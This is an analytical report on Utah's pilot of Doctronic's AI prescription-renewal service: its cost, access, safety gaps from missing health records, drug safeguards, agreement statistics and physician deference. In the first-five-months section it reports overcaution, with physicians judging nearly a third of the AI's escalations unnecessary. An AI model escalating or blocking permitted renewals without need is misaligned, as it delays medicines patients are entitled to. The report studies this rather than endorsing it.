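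But a shortage of doctors doesn't necessarily mean a long wait for a renewal. Doctronic cited an average wait of 26 days to see a primary care doctor, but Medical Economics reported that this figure applies to new patients in major cities. An established patient can often message the doctor's office or have the pharmacy contact it. Doctronic itself argued, in defending the safety of its system, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any patient contact. If so, the usual alternative to the AI is a few clicks by someone in a clinic, which may take minutes or days but seldom takes 26 days.

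The comparison with new-patient appointments is fairer for people who have no regular doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited a 2023 estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, while national estimates run from about 10 to 25 percent. The office said the wait for a new-patient appointment in Utah can be weeks or months and the AI could cut it to minutes. It expected the service to help these patients, rural residents and people between doctors the most.

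But these patients could already use telehealth. Doctronic offers video visits at any hour for $39 and told the state that it had more than 100 physicians in Utah. Anyone who can complete the AI renewal has an internet connection and a camera, so they could usually have seen one of those physicians the same day. The AI saves them up to $39 and perhaps an hour. Only someone who did not know about telehealth or could not pay for it would save the three weeks in the company's example.

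The promised speed also fits a later stage of the pilot better than the current one, because in Phase One the patient's wait depends on how quickly the reviewing physician responds. Pavelle's 30-minute figure may include this review, but he gave no data. The agreement requires the company to measure the time from request to pharmacy only in Phase Three.

### Who would save money

At launch, Doctronic charged patients $4 per renewal, compared with $39 for a video visit. Someone who would otherwise have taken an unpaid morning off and driven to a clinic could have saved much more. But a patient whose own doctor renews prescriptions for free by message would have paid $4 extra for the convenience.

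The fee could also have added up over a year. One drug renewed every 90 days would have cost about $16 a year, but three drugs renewed every 30 days would have cost $144. A doctor could renew all three in one $39 visit. Doctronic has since dropped the fee, though its wording leaves room for a future charge, which patients would pay themselves.

Insurers would save money whenever a renewal replaced a visit they would have covered. If adherence improved, they would also pay for more medicine, and would save money overall only if the extra drugs prevented enough illness. Downing told Managed Healthcare Executive that if a renewal service also sells to insurers, people should ask whether it is designed mainly for patients' health or to control "pharmacy spend".

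Doctronic could gain even from free renewals because it also sells doctor visits. Its limit on consecutive renewals is a sensible safeguard, but it means that a patient without a regular doctor will eventually need a visit. Some of the safeguards the state proposed in May would make such visits more frequent. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at about day 90. Patients on that drug would save less than the promise of a renewal without an appointment suggests.

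The pilot hasn't yet saved much clinician time either. As long as doctors review every renewal, the pilot mostly moves the work from the patient's own clinic to Doctronic's physicians. When a reviewer asks for more information before agreeing to a renewal, a second physician also looks at the case. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work". Having the AI draft the decision may well make each review quicker, but nobody has published the time per case.

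Phase Three would save more. If the AI kept escalating 28 percent of requests, as it did in the first five months, and doctors checked 5 to 10 percent of the renewals it approved, they would handle about a third of all requests instead of reviewing every one. The saving would shrink if Utah required more visits and grow if Doctronic made the AI less cautious.

### What the pilot has measured

In January, the Utah Department of Commerce said the pilot "is tracking" adherence, refill timeliness, access, workflow efficiency and cost. The agreement's benchmarks deal mainly with the AI's decisions, with patient satisfaction and time to renewal added in Phase Three. None of them covers adherence or cost, although the company's monthly reports must include "impact analyses", which the agreement does not define.

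About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that it "does not yet have robust evidence on benefits". The office explained that it had agreed with Doctronic to collect safety data first and to add economic and public health outcomes later, including effects on particular groups of patients. That order is reasonable for a trial of a new way to prescribe, but it meant that the benefits described in the January announcement were still unproven and that the state was not yet collecting most of the data that could confirm them.

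The office had received some favorable feedback. People mentioned service in several languages, availability at all hours, immediate answers and, in some cases, a more thorough medical history. Some pharmacists found the service convenient when a patient needed a new authorization. These advantages are believable, particularly for patients who work long shifts or speak little English, but the office called the feedback anecdotal and described the benefits as potential.

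The May memo was less consistent. In one passage, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that adherence and cost "are being tracked", but it cited the January press release, which predated the office's own statement that most outcome measures would come later. Elsewhere, the office called the public health benefits "prospective" and referred to evidence that the pilot was in a position to produce.

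The figures released since then mostly concern the AI's decisions and how many people used it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, so about three in four did not end in the quick AI renewal that supporters had described. Those requests could have been ineligible, abandoned or passed to a doctor, so they are not all failures.

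Use has also fallen well short of the tens of thousands of patients the founders thought possible in the first year. The number of patients is probably even lower than the number of requests, since Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. He called repeat use "off the charts" but gave no figure. Repeat use suggests that patients like the service, but it doesn't show that they take their medicine more regularly.

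Low use and a contract change will both delay the evidence on benefits, because the state had planned to measure most outcomes after Phase One. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has tightened the rule for leaving that phase, so each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group. If the groups match the formulary's nine classes and only renewals completed by the AI count, no more than two classes could have reached 250 by the end of September.

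A simple comparison between Doctronic's users and other patients would be misleading. People who seek out a renewal service want to keep taking their drugs, so they would probably take them more consistently than average even if the service had no effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its memo that it does not know how the people who choose the service differ from those who don't. A better test would be to offer the service to a random selection of patients whose prescriptions were about to expire and let the rest renew as usual. Researchers could then use pharmacy records to compare how many days each group had the drug available. This wouldn't prove that patients took the drug, but it would show whether faster renewals close the gaps in supply that the state and the company set out to prevent.

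## Whether the AI would miss reasons not to renew a drug

The critics' first claim was that the AI would renew drugs for patients who should no longer take them. This can happen even when the original prescription was right, because the patient may since have aged, fallen ill, started other medicines or seen other doctors. However well the AI reasons, it can only respond to changes it has information about.

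### How a safe prescription becomes unsafe

Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, which tend to work less well with age. If the kidneys weaken enough, such a drug builds up in the blood even though the patient's dose hasn't changed. A blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, shows the decline, often long before the patient feels anything.

A useful drug can suddenly become dangerous if the patient develops a new illness or a second doctor prescribes something that interacts badly with it. Some drugs cause gradual damage, as prednisone does to bones over months or years. A patient may also still have a bottle of a drug that a doctor has already told them to stop taking.

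A patient can report a hospital stay, and a pharmacy record can show a new prescription, but detecting a low potassium level takes a laboratory test. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the Medical Licensing Board, said in May that an AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it has, and that patients may leave out part of their history, intentionally or not, according to the board's minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026). Patients who answer every question truthfully but don't know the relevant fact are even harder to protect.

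### What the AI sees and what a health record adds

The AI works from the patient's answers, a photo of the label and the Surescripts record. Surescripts can fill some gaps in the patient's memory, but it is less reliable when a doctor has stopped a drug, because the doctor may tell the patient without writing a new prescription. The old prescription then still looks current, and the patient just seems late picking it up.

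In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed information that a health record may contain but Surescripts does not reliably show. The table lists those items alongside the nearest substitute in Doctronic's protocol.

| In a health record | Nearest substitute in the pilot | Example from the formulary |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, liver, thyroid and electrolyte results | The patient's word that the tests took place | Metformin, atorvastatin, levothyroxine |
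| Blood pressure and heart rate over time | Questions about symptoms | Lisinopril, metoprolol |
| New diagnoses and pregnancy | A question about recent changes in health | Sertraline |
| Reactions to a single dose of a drug | A question about allergies | Any drug |
| Discharge summaries and specialists' notes | The patient's account, or a newer prescription | Apixaban |
| The doctor's monitoring plans and concerns | None | Prednisone |

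The drug database that Doctronic uses can warn that a drug is unsafe for someone with a certain disease, but only if the AI has information showing that the patient has the disease.

Health records are incomplete too. The office noted that about 96 percent of US acute care hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians used certified electronic records in 2021, but their systems often fail to exchange information. A patient with a cardiologist in one hospital group and a family doctor in another may have two partial records, so an AI that retrieved only one could miss a crucial result.

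### Four drugs from the formulary

The missing information matters more for some drugs than for others. The following patients are hypothetical, but each takes a drug on the formulary Utah originally approved.

Apixaban prevents blood clots, including those that cause strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Suppose a woman who has taken it for two years is hospitalized with a bleeding stomach ulcer. Her doctors tell her to stop apixaban until she has seen a specialist, and they send her home with pantoprazole to heal the ulcer. Her old apixaban bottle still shows her name and the usual dose. Surescripts shows the pantoprazole, but many people take that for heartburn, so it doesn't by itself reveal the ulcer.

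The questionnaire has a good chance of catching this, since it covers recent changes in health and few people forget a recent hospital stay. It is less likely to catch the ulcer a month earlier, when it is bleeding slowly and she notices only that she is tired. A blood count would show the blood loss. A pharmacist might also spot the danger if she bought ibuprofen at the counter, since it can cause ulcers and add to the risk of bleeding on apixaban.

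Refusing the renewal can also be unsafe. Many patients should restart apixaban once an ulcer has healed, because they risk a stroke without it. The specialist's notes would show when to restart, and if the AI doesn't have them, it should refer the patient to a doctor quickly.

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had specifically raised concerns about bleeding from blood thinners, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Smith's point about omitted history is especially important here, because a bleeding episode that a patient doesn't mention may be the only warning the AI would get.

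*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial by hospital pharmacists in Costa Rica (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026), lists anticoagulants among the drugs that can do substantial harm when a decision is based on incomplete information. The pharmacists argued that an AI should point out missing facts, such as kidney function, and in some cases ask for them instead of recommending a treatment. They proposed banning AI from starting, stopping or substantially changing such drugs on its own, but a renewal does none of these.

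The right dose of apixaban can change while the prescription stays the same. Under the US prescribing information, patients with atrial fibrillation should take half the usual dose if they meet two of three criteria: being at least 80 years old, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 milligrams per deciliter. The AI can get the patient's age from the photo ID and ask for their weight, but measuring creatinine requires a blood test.

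Flecainide corrects abnormal heart rhythms, but it can cause dangerous ones in a damaged heart and raises the risk of death after a heart attack. A man who started it with an otherwise healthy heart might have a heart attack five years later. He would probably mention it if asked. Surescripts would also show a cluster of new prescriptions, perhaps clopidogrel, atorvastatin and metoprolol, that a pharmacist would recognize as typical after a heart attack. Any of these checks could stop the renewal.

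Heart disease can also develop without an obvious event. The heart muscle may weaken while the patient blames his breathlessness on age. An electrocardiogram or an ultrasound of the heart could reveal the problem, but neither the questionnaire nor the pharmacist can. When a patient renews the drug online, a doctor loses the chance to order those tests at a renewal visit.

**Chlorthalidone with disturbed electrolytes.** Chlorthalidone lowers blood pressure by making the kidneys pass more salt and water. It can also lower potassium, which may disturb the heart's rhythm, and sodium, which may cause confusion and falls. Mild cases often cause no symptoms, and people easily attribute tiredness or cramps to something else.

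The AI asks whether the patient has had the blood tests needed for the drug. A patient may truthfully answer "yes" without knowing the results, and the pharmacist usually can't see them either. Only blood tests can detect the problems they check for, so a health record helps only if someone ordered the tests.

**Sertraline after a bipolar diagnosis.** Sertraline is an antidepressant, and antidepressants can help trigger mania, a state of abnormally high energy and poor judgment, in some people with bipolar disorder. A new bipolar diagnosis is a reason to review the prescription but not necessarily to stop it, because psychiatrists sometimes continue an antidepressant alongside a mood stabilizer. If the psychiatrist prescribed lithium, a mood stabilizer, Surescripts could show it and a pharmacist might ask why the patient was taking it. If the patient refused any new drug, the diagnosis might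 appear only in the health record.

The questionnaire could even give false reassurance. A patient who is becoming manic may report that sertraline is working better than ever. Other patients may leave out their diagnosis because they reject it or feel ashamed. A clinician in the same room might notice that a patient was talking unusually fast. The state conceded in its memorandum that a text exchange does not directly reproduce this kind of observation. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on the editorial advisory board of Drug Topics, told the magazine that letting an AI authorize renewals would not be prudent, "especially ones regarding mental health care".

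About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. This is only partly reassuring. The agreement requires the company to report harm of which it "becomes aware", and an emergency department treating a patient who collapsed from low potassium may never connect the collapse with an online renewal. Smith said in March that he feared the state would not act until "we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

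### The pharmacist as the last check

In Phases Two and Three, a pharmacist may be the only clinician who looks at a renewal before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic called this check "an additional layer of clinical oversight" in its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

Pharmacists have some advantages over the AI. They know what their own pharmacy has supplied, may remember the customer, and can ask a question when something seems wrong. But they generally can't see the patient's laboratory results or discharge notes. They are therefore most useful for catching drug interactions, which the AI can also check for, and least useful for catching changes that show up only in a test. In the examples above, a pharmacist might well help the patients on apixaban and sertraline but could do little for the one on chlorthalidone.

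If a pharmacist sends a doubtful renewal back, the Doctronic physician can question the patient further but may also lack the health record. Pharmacists need time to notice problems, and Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues warned that checking a growing number of AI recommendations on top of their other duties could increase their workload. They wrote that human review may become a formality without enough time and information.

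Until Phase Two, the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to measure how often pharmacists escalate renewals. That figure would be useful in Phase One, when a pharmacist's objection would reveal a problem that both the AI and the reviewing physician had missed.

### How doctors renew prescriptions

The best defense of the AI is that doctors also miss reasons not to renew a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued in its memorandum that in many primary care practices, renewal requests go into a queue, where a covering clinician who may not know the patient approves them with little review of recent test results or changes in health. The office acknowledged that precise national data on the depth of these reviews are limited. Its source for this description was a trade magazine article about medical record systems that fail to connect.

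In *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* (2021), Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues studied 12 physicians at the municipal health center in Kirkkonummi, Finland, between April and July 2019. The center serves about 40,000 people. A researcher watched five of the physicians renew prescriptions for 31 to 73 minutes each and encouraged them to think aloud. The other seven discussed the findings in two hour-long focus groups.

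The physicians knew that renewing a drug is a treatment decision, but said that it sometimes became a technical task. They received many requests and had too little time set aside for them. Patient information was scattered across several systems, and the center's medication lists were rarely up to date. When they didn't know a patient, they had to weigh the risk of renewing a drug without proper monitoring against the risk of leaving the patient without the drug.

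Some differences from the Finnish system favor Doctronic. Finnish patients could not add information to a renewal request, whereas Doctronic questions its patients every time. Finnish prescriptions are also usually valid for two years, while a patient who relies on Doctronic answers its questions at least four times a year.

But the Finnish physicians, unlike the AI, could open the patient's record, look up laboratory results and check whether a drug was meant to continue. They turned down some requests when they could find no clear treatment plan and did not know how to monitor the drug. They were willing to renew even warfarin, an older blood thinner, without a special check-up, but only for patients who already had regular follow-up or blood tests. Doctronic's protocol does not give the AI a potassium result, which a doctor can look up but may not check when in a hurry.

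Oravainen and colleagues did not measure how many unsafe renewals the physicians approved, so their study can't show whether Doctronic would do better or worse. All 12 physicians worked at one center, and those who were observed may have taken more care than usual. The center also gives every resident a personal physician, which may make its renewals safer than those elsewhere. The study supports the claim that doctors often renew under pressure, but not the claim that their access to records makes no difference.

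The other half of the defense is that Utah lets pharmacists rely on dispensing history alone for emergency refills. Most other states have similar rules. Telehealth companies have also renewed prescriptions for years without seeing records from the patient's previous doctors.

These comparisons show that the AI's lack of information is not unusual, but the memorandum itself called them "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". A pharmacist providing an emergency refill can talk to the patient face to face and already has the prescription on file. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, whereas a Doctronic patient may renew several times in a row before having to see a clinician.

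### Three options for health records

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three ways to deal with the missing records:

- **Option A** would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit to the site. Doctronic would then start its own record for the patient.
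- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend the same two steps, but patients could decline both and still use the AI. Doctronic would record their reasons.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office recommended Option B. It argued that Option A would make renewals only modestly safer, because the formulary already excluded the drugs for which records matter most and physicians reviewed every renewal in Phase One. It thought patients under Option B would be about as well protected as those who renew through telehealth or a busy clinic. It also wanted to learn why patients decline to share their records.

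Yet the office acknowledged that missing information generally matters most in chronic disease management, and that the pilot targets this kind of care. A stable patient's blood pressure, kidney function and mood can change gradually between renewals, and neither a single Surescripts query nor a single conversation with the AI reliably shows the trend.

Phase One physician review is weak support for the office's choice. The review before supply is temporary, and according to Fierce Healthcare, the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. They could correct poor reasoning about that information, but they would also miss a kidney test that the AI never saw. The rate at which physicians agree with the AI therefore can't show how often both lacked a crucial fact.

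The office also exaggerated how many people Option A would shut out. It worried about patients with no regular doctor, but they could take the free telehealth appointment, so Option A would exclude only people who could not or would not use either. But critics who favor a strict requirement may expect too much from it. A record that begins with a video visit contains what the patient tells the doctor, so it would fill the gap for chlorthalidone only if the doctor also ordered a blood test.

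### Safeguards for particular drugs

In late April, Utah's Department of Commerce told KUER that the licensing board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions". Some board members had worried about specific drugs on the list. On 6 May, after consulting clinical experts, the department's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed new safeguards for several drugs in response to such concerns.

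| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the formulary, along with similar heart rhythm drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Before each refill, ask about signs of bleeding (including in the brain), new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Send any "yes" to a physician. Limit the first supply to 30 days, require a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that, and have current laboratory results on file before release |
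| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | No autonomous renewal of short courses. For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone | A blood test of electrolytes and kidney function on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

These proposals would help three of the four hypothetical patients. The woman on apixaban would have to answer a direct question about black stools, a sign of bleeding in the stomach, and would need recent laboratory results. The man on flecainide could no longer renew that drug through the service. The patient on chlorthalidone would have a blood test, although the wording doesn't make clear whether it must come before the first refill.

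The patient on sertraline would get no new protection, because the memorandum proposes no safeguard for antidepressants. It does give a bipolar diagnosis in someone taking an antidepressant like sertraline as an example of what a health record can reveal, but under Option B the patient could still decline to share the record.

The office proposed no screening for some other drugs with similar risks. One is ticagrelor, another drug on the formulary that prevents clots and can cause bleeding. Hydrochlorothiazide, furosemide and torsemide can also disturb electrolytes, but the office proposed a blood test only for chlorthalidone. The office most likely responded to the drugs that board members had complained about and did not go through the list class by class.

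### Whether the formulary excluded drugs that need blood tests

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that the formulary "explicitly excludes" drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the agreement it cited explicitly excludes only controlled substances, and its drug list includes many drugs for which doctors monitor patients with blood tests.

Levothyroxine is one, and spironolactone is another. Spironolactone treats heart failure and high blood pressure, but it can raise potassium to dangerous levels, especially in patients with weak kidneys. Lisinopril, which is also on the list, can raise potassium too. Doctors often prescribe the two together for heart failure, so the patient's potassium level, rather than an automatic interaction warning, would determine whether to renew them. Physicians in the Finnish study found interaction alerts useful for detecting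 serious interactions but thought that most alerts had little clinical importance.

The memorandum also contradicts its own claim that the formulary excludes drugs that need monitoring. It cites kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins as examples of useful information in a health record, and the formulary includes metformin and five statins. It later proposes laboratory checks for apixaban and chlorthalidone.

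Doctronic's list of renewable drugs leaves out some riskier ones, including warfarin, lithium, methotrexate and digoxin, for which a helpful dose is close to a harmful one. Before launch, Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists recommended removing several other higher-risk drugs, and the state says the list reflected their advice. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had removed all injectables for safety.

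The formulary excluded some of the most hazardous drugs. But the office used the stronger claim to argue that requiring health records would add little protection, and that argument fails for levothyroxine, spironolactone and the other listed drugs that need blood tests.

### Which changes took effect

The memorandum made proposals, and the best evidence of what Utah adopted is a set of undated slides the state prepared for the licensing board. The slides list "one drug removed from formulary", "clarification of process on certain drugs" and improved requirements for health records and continuity of care, but give no details.

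The slides probably date from the board's meeting on 18 June. Minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026) show that Boyd presented updates to the pilots that day, then discussed long-term regulatory models, risks and benefits, as the slides do. On 21 May he had already told the board about changes, so some may have been in place by then. Neither set of minutes names the drug.

It was most likely flecainide, the only drug that the memorandum named for removal and the only one that the formulary listed under the diagnosis "arrhythmia". In August, Fierce Healthcare reported that the list had 191 drugs, which would fit the removal of one drug from the original 192. But journalists were already using the figure of 191 in January, so the August figure does not confirm the change.

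The "improved" record requirement may be Option B, since the office had recommended it, but it could also be stricter or looser. The "clarification" could mean that Doctronic must now have a recent kidney test before the AI renews apixaban, or only that it asks more questions about bleeding. These would protect patients very differently, and the slides do not show which one Utah chose.

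## What the accuracy figures show

The figures on how well Doctronic's AI performs come from the company's 2025 study of urgent care visits and from the pilot's first five months. Both sets mostly count how often a clinician agreed with the AI, which is much easier to measure than safety.

### The urgent care study

The 99.2 percent match that supporters quoted in January comes from the company's own research. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI with clinicians in 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. All eight authors own shares in Doctronic, and two are its founders. The median patient was 39, and the most common conditions were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis.

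Each patient first answered the AI's questions by text, for a median of about eight minutes. The AI then wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. The researchers used another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to decide whether the two notes matched, without identifying which note was the AI's.

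The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 of the 500 visits (81 percent), and their treatment plans were compatible in 496 (99.2 percent). Treatment matched more often partly because different diagnoses can call for the same treatment. The AI's plans were also long and full of conditional recommendations, so a clinician's short plan could easily match part of one. GPT-4 rated how similar the clinical picture was in each pair of notes on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was only 6.1.

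Two of the published examples show that plans could differ and still count as a match. In one, GPT-4 counted the AI's and the clinician's plans as aligned for a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat. The AI ranked a viral infection first and strep throat third, and suggested a strep test, with antibiotics if the result was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just had strep, which the AI's note did not mention, and decided to treat the woman for it.

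The other patient was a 66-year-old woman with thrush. The AI recorded no recent changes in her medicines, but the clinician learned that she had taken an antibiotic the week before, which can cause thrush. The AI also suggested ibuprofen for pain, although its own note listed two blood pressure drugs, valsartan and hydrochlorothiazide. Taking ibuprofen with both can injure the kidneys. The clinician prescribed only an antifungal, and GPT-4 again counted the plans as a match. Doctronic's renewal service checks interactions against a commercial database, so it might well catch this combination. But the 99.2 percent figure is not evidence that it would, because a plan with this problem counted as a success.

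A physician also reviewed the visits in which GPT-4 found that the top diagnoses differed. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9. In another 36 the diagnoses were actually the same, and in 17 it was unclear which was better. These results favor the AI, although its notes were recognizable by their writing style. The researchers reported no similar review of the visits in which the diagnoses matched, such as the thrush case.

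Hayat and colleagues wrote that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy", because they did not follow up patients to see who had been right. They also acknowledged that clinicians who read the AI's note first may have been drawn toward its conclusions. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* nevertheless claimed "accuracy matching that of experienced human physicians", and the company's proposal to Utah also cited the study as evidence of accuracy.

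According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the study convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. On launch day, Deseret News (2026) listed the 99 percent match among its key points.

However, the study covered urgent care visits, not renewals. In urgent care, the clinician works out what is causing a new complaint. A renewal patient often feels fine, and the clinician has to notice the occasional reason to stop or change a drug. About half of the patients in the study had two or more chronic conditions, so not all were simple cases, but nobody tested whether the AI could tell which of their long-term medicines were still safe.

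### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main results the state released from the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28 percent of cases. Physicians considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overcautious.

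Out of 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 87 |

The 91 percent figure covers only the cases in which the AI recommended renewal. Across all 1,000 requests, physicians agreed with the AI in about 848, or 85 percent. In more than half of the disagreements, the AI was too careful.

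Critics worried that the AI might not notice when a patient needs a doctor's attention. In this table, physicians thought that 258 requests needed more than a simple renewal. The AI rightly escalated 193 of them, about three quarters, and would have approved the other 65. That rate is less reassuring than the 91 percent figure, though it doesn't mean that approving those 65 requests would have been unsafe.

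When a reviewer asked for more information, a second physician also reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. By that measure, about 22 of the 65 disputed renewals would still be disputed, and the share of cases the AI caught would rise to about 90 percent.

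But Fierce Healthcare did not describe a second review of the 655 renewals that the first physician approved. Rechecking just the disagreements could only raise the agreement rate, even though another physician might have questioned some of the approved renewals too.

Press accounts of the results don't give the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so the five-month sample probably contained a few hundred at most. If it contained 200 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86 to 94 percent, given sampling error alone.

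The 72 percent figure probably leaves out many requests, since 72 percent of the 2,317 requests patients had made by then would be nearly 1,700 renewals. It most likely covers only requests that reached a decision by the AI.

### When a doctor wants more information

The 9 percent is not an error rate, because a doctor can ask for a blood test without having found an error. Suppose the AI recommends renewing spironolactone, which can raise potassium, and the reviewer wants a recent potassium result first. The renewal would have been harmless if the result is normal but could have put the patient in hospital if it is high, and nobody knows which until the result arrives.

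Those cases still matter because in Phase One, the patient doesn't get the drug until someone answers the reviewer's question, but in Phase Three, the AI would send the same renewal straight to the pharmacy, usually without anyone raising the question.

The state could clear up much of this by publishing what happened to the disputed cases. If only one of every 65 patients had a reason not to renew, the reviewers were mostly being careful, but if 20 did, the AI was missing patients it should have caught.

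About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that Doctronic had analyzed the disagreements using a published scale of medical risk and rated them "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". The State of Utah later told the licensing board that the risk was "generally mild".

This is mildly reassuring, but the office gave no counts, and the analyses came from Doctronic. They also covered only cases where a physician and the AI disagreed, so a danger that both missed would not be rated.

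The overcautious escalations are a smaller worry because they mostly take up patients' time. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wrote that it was not rushing to reduce it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

Making the AI less cautious would speed up some of the 87 overcautious cases but would probably also let through some of the 193 that did need a doctor, because the AI cannot identify in advance which escalations a doctor will consider unnecessary. The five-month results would then apply to an older version of the system, and Utah would need to measure the new one.

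### Doctors who see the AI's answer first

Steinbrook predicted in January that supervising clinicians would tend to approve whatever the AI recommended. Hayat and colleagues had already recognized the same risk in their own study and recommended testing clinicians who had not seen the AI's note. The pilot didn't adopt that design. Under its protocol, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published with the agreement, physicians must assess the AI's clinical reasoning, so they presumably see that reasoning before deciding whether to agree.

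The reviewers questioned 9 percent of the recommended renewals, so they were not simply approving everything. But they thought nearly a third of the escalations were unnecessary, which means they were more than three times as likely to disagree with the AI when it was cautious as when it recommended a renewal. The AI may be overcautious, as the state believes, or the reviewers may lean toward approval. The published figures can't separate the two explanations.

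The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits when more renewals go through without a doctor. Even an honest reviewer who is unsure whether a blood test is worth the delay may be influenced by what colleagues usually do or by how the AI has described the case.

The state could test for deference by having physicians record their own decisions before they see the AI's. This would be slower, but it would be needed only for a sample of renewals. It would be better to use physicians from outside the company, particularly if they could also see the patient's health record, because they could then find cases in which Doctronic's reviewer and the AI had agreed and were both wrong.

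Utah had begun an independent review by August, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the state's slides also list outside validation of the company's data. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that the state was bringing in outside evaluators as it started further pilots. The value of an outside review will depend on whether the evaluators can see health records or only read the patients' conversations with the AI.

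According to the slides shown to the board, clinicians also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible standard, since an AI shouldn't be expected to agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other. But measuring it properly requires two physicians to judge the same random set of cases separately. In the process Fierce Healthcare described, the second physician saw only disputed cases and usually sided with the AI against the first physician.

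Even a perfect agreement rate would not show what happened to patients afterwards. Finding out would require contacting them after a few months or checking hospital and laboratory records. Doctronic's protocol calls for reviewing clinical outcomes only in Phase Three, once a year. The agreement runs for 12 months unless the state extends it, and the pilot was still in Phase One eight months after launch.

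### What zero serious incidents can show

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. That is more reassuring if the pilot had handled many renewals by then.

If each renewal has the same small chance, *p*, of causing serious harm, the chance that *n* renewals in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that caused serious harm in 1.2 percent of renewals, or about one in 83, would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 250 renewals without causing any.

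Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* cases with no incident, the highest plausible incident rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

| Renewals with no serious incident | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 600 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower, or even zero. Hayat and colleagues reasoned similarly. They found no invented diagnoses or treatments in 500 visits, but reported that the true rate could be as high as 0.7 percent.

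The rule assumes that someone would notice and report every incident, which is unlikely here. If only half of the serious incidents reached the state, the limit after 250 renewals would double to 2.4 percent. Some harms also take longer than three months to appear.

The table also treats all renewals as alike. If 250 renewals were spread evenly over the formulary's nine classes, each class would have about 28, and zero incidents in 28 renewals would leave a rate of about 10 percent plausible. The state's newer rule of 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs is an improvement because zero incidents would then lower the upper limit on the plausible rate to 1.2 percent for each group.

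Later patients may also differ from the first ones. If the first users were mostly healthy people comfortable with technology, their results might not hold for older patients on several drugs. Uncertainty about who chooses the service was one reason the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in May that the safety of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence".

The largest problem is that a physician authorized every renewal in Phase One, so a record with no serious incidents is evidence about the AI and the physician working together. If physicians stopped the most dangerous renewals, that record would reveal little about the AI alone. No disagreement was rated higher than "minor-to-moderate", which suggests they did not have to, but the ratings are only as reliable as the information the reviewers had.

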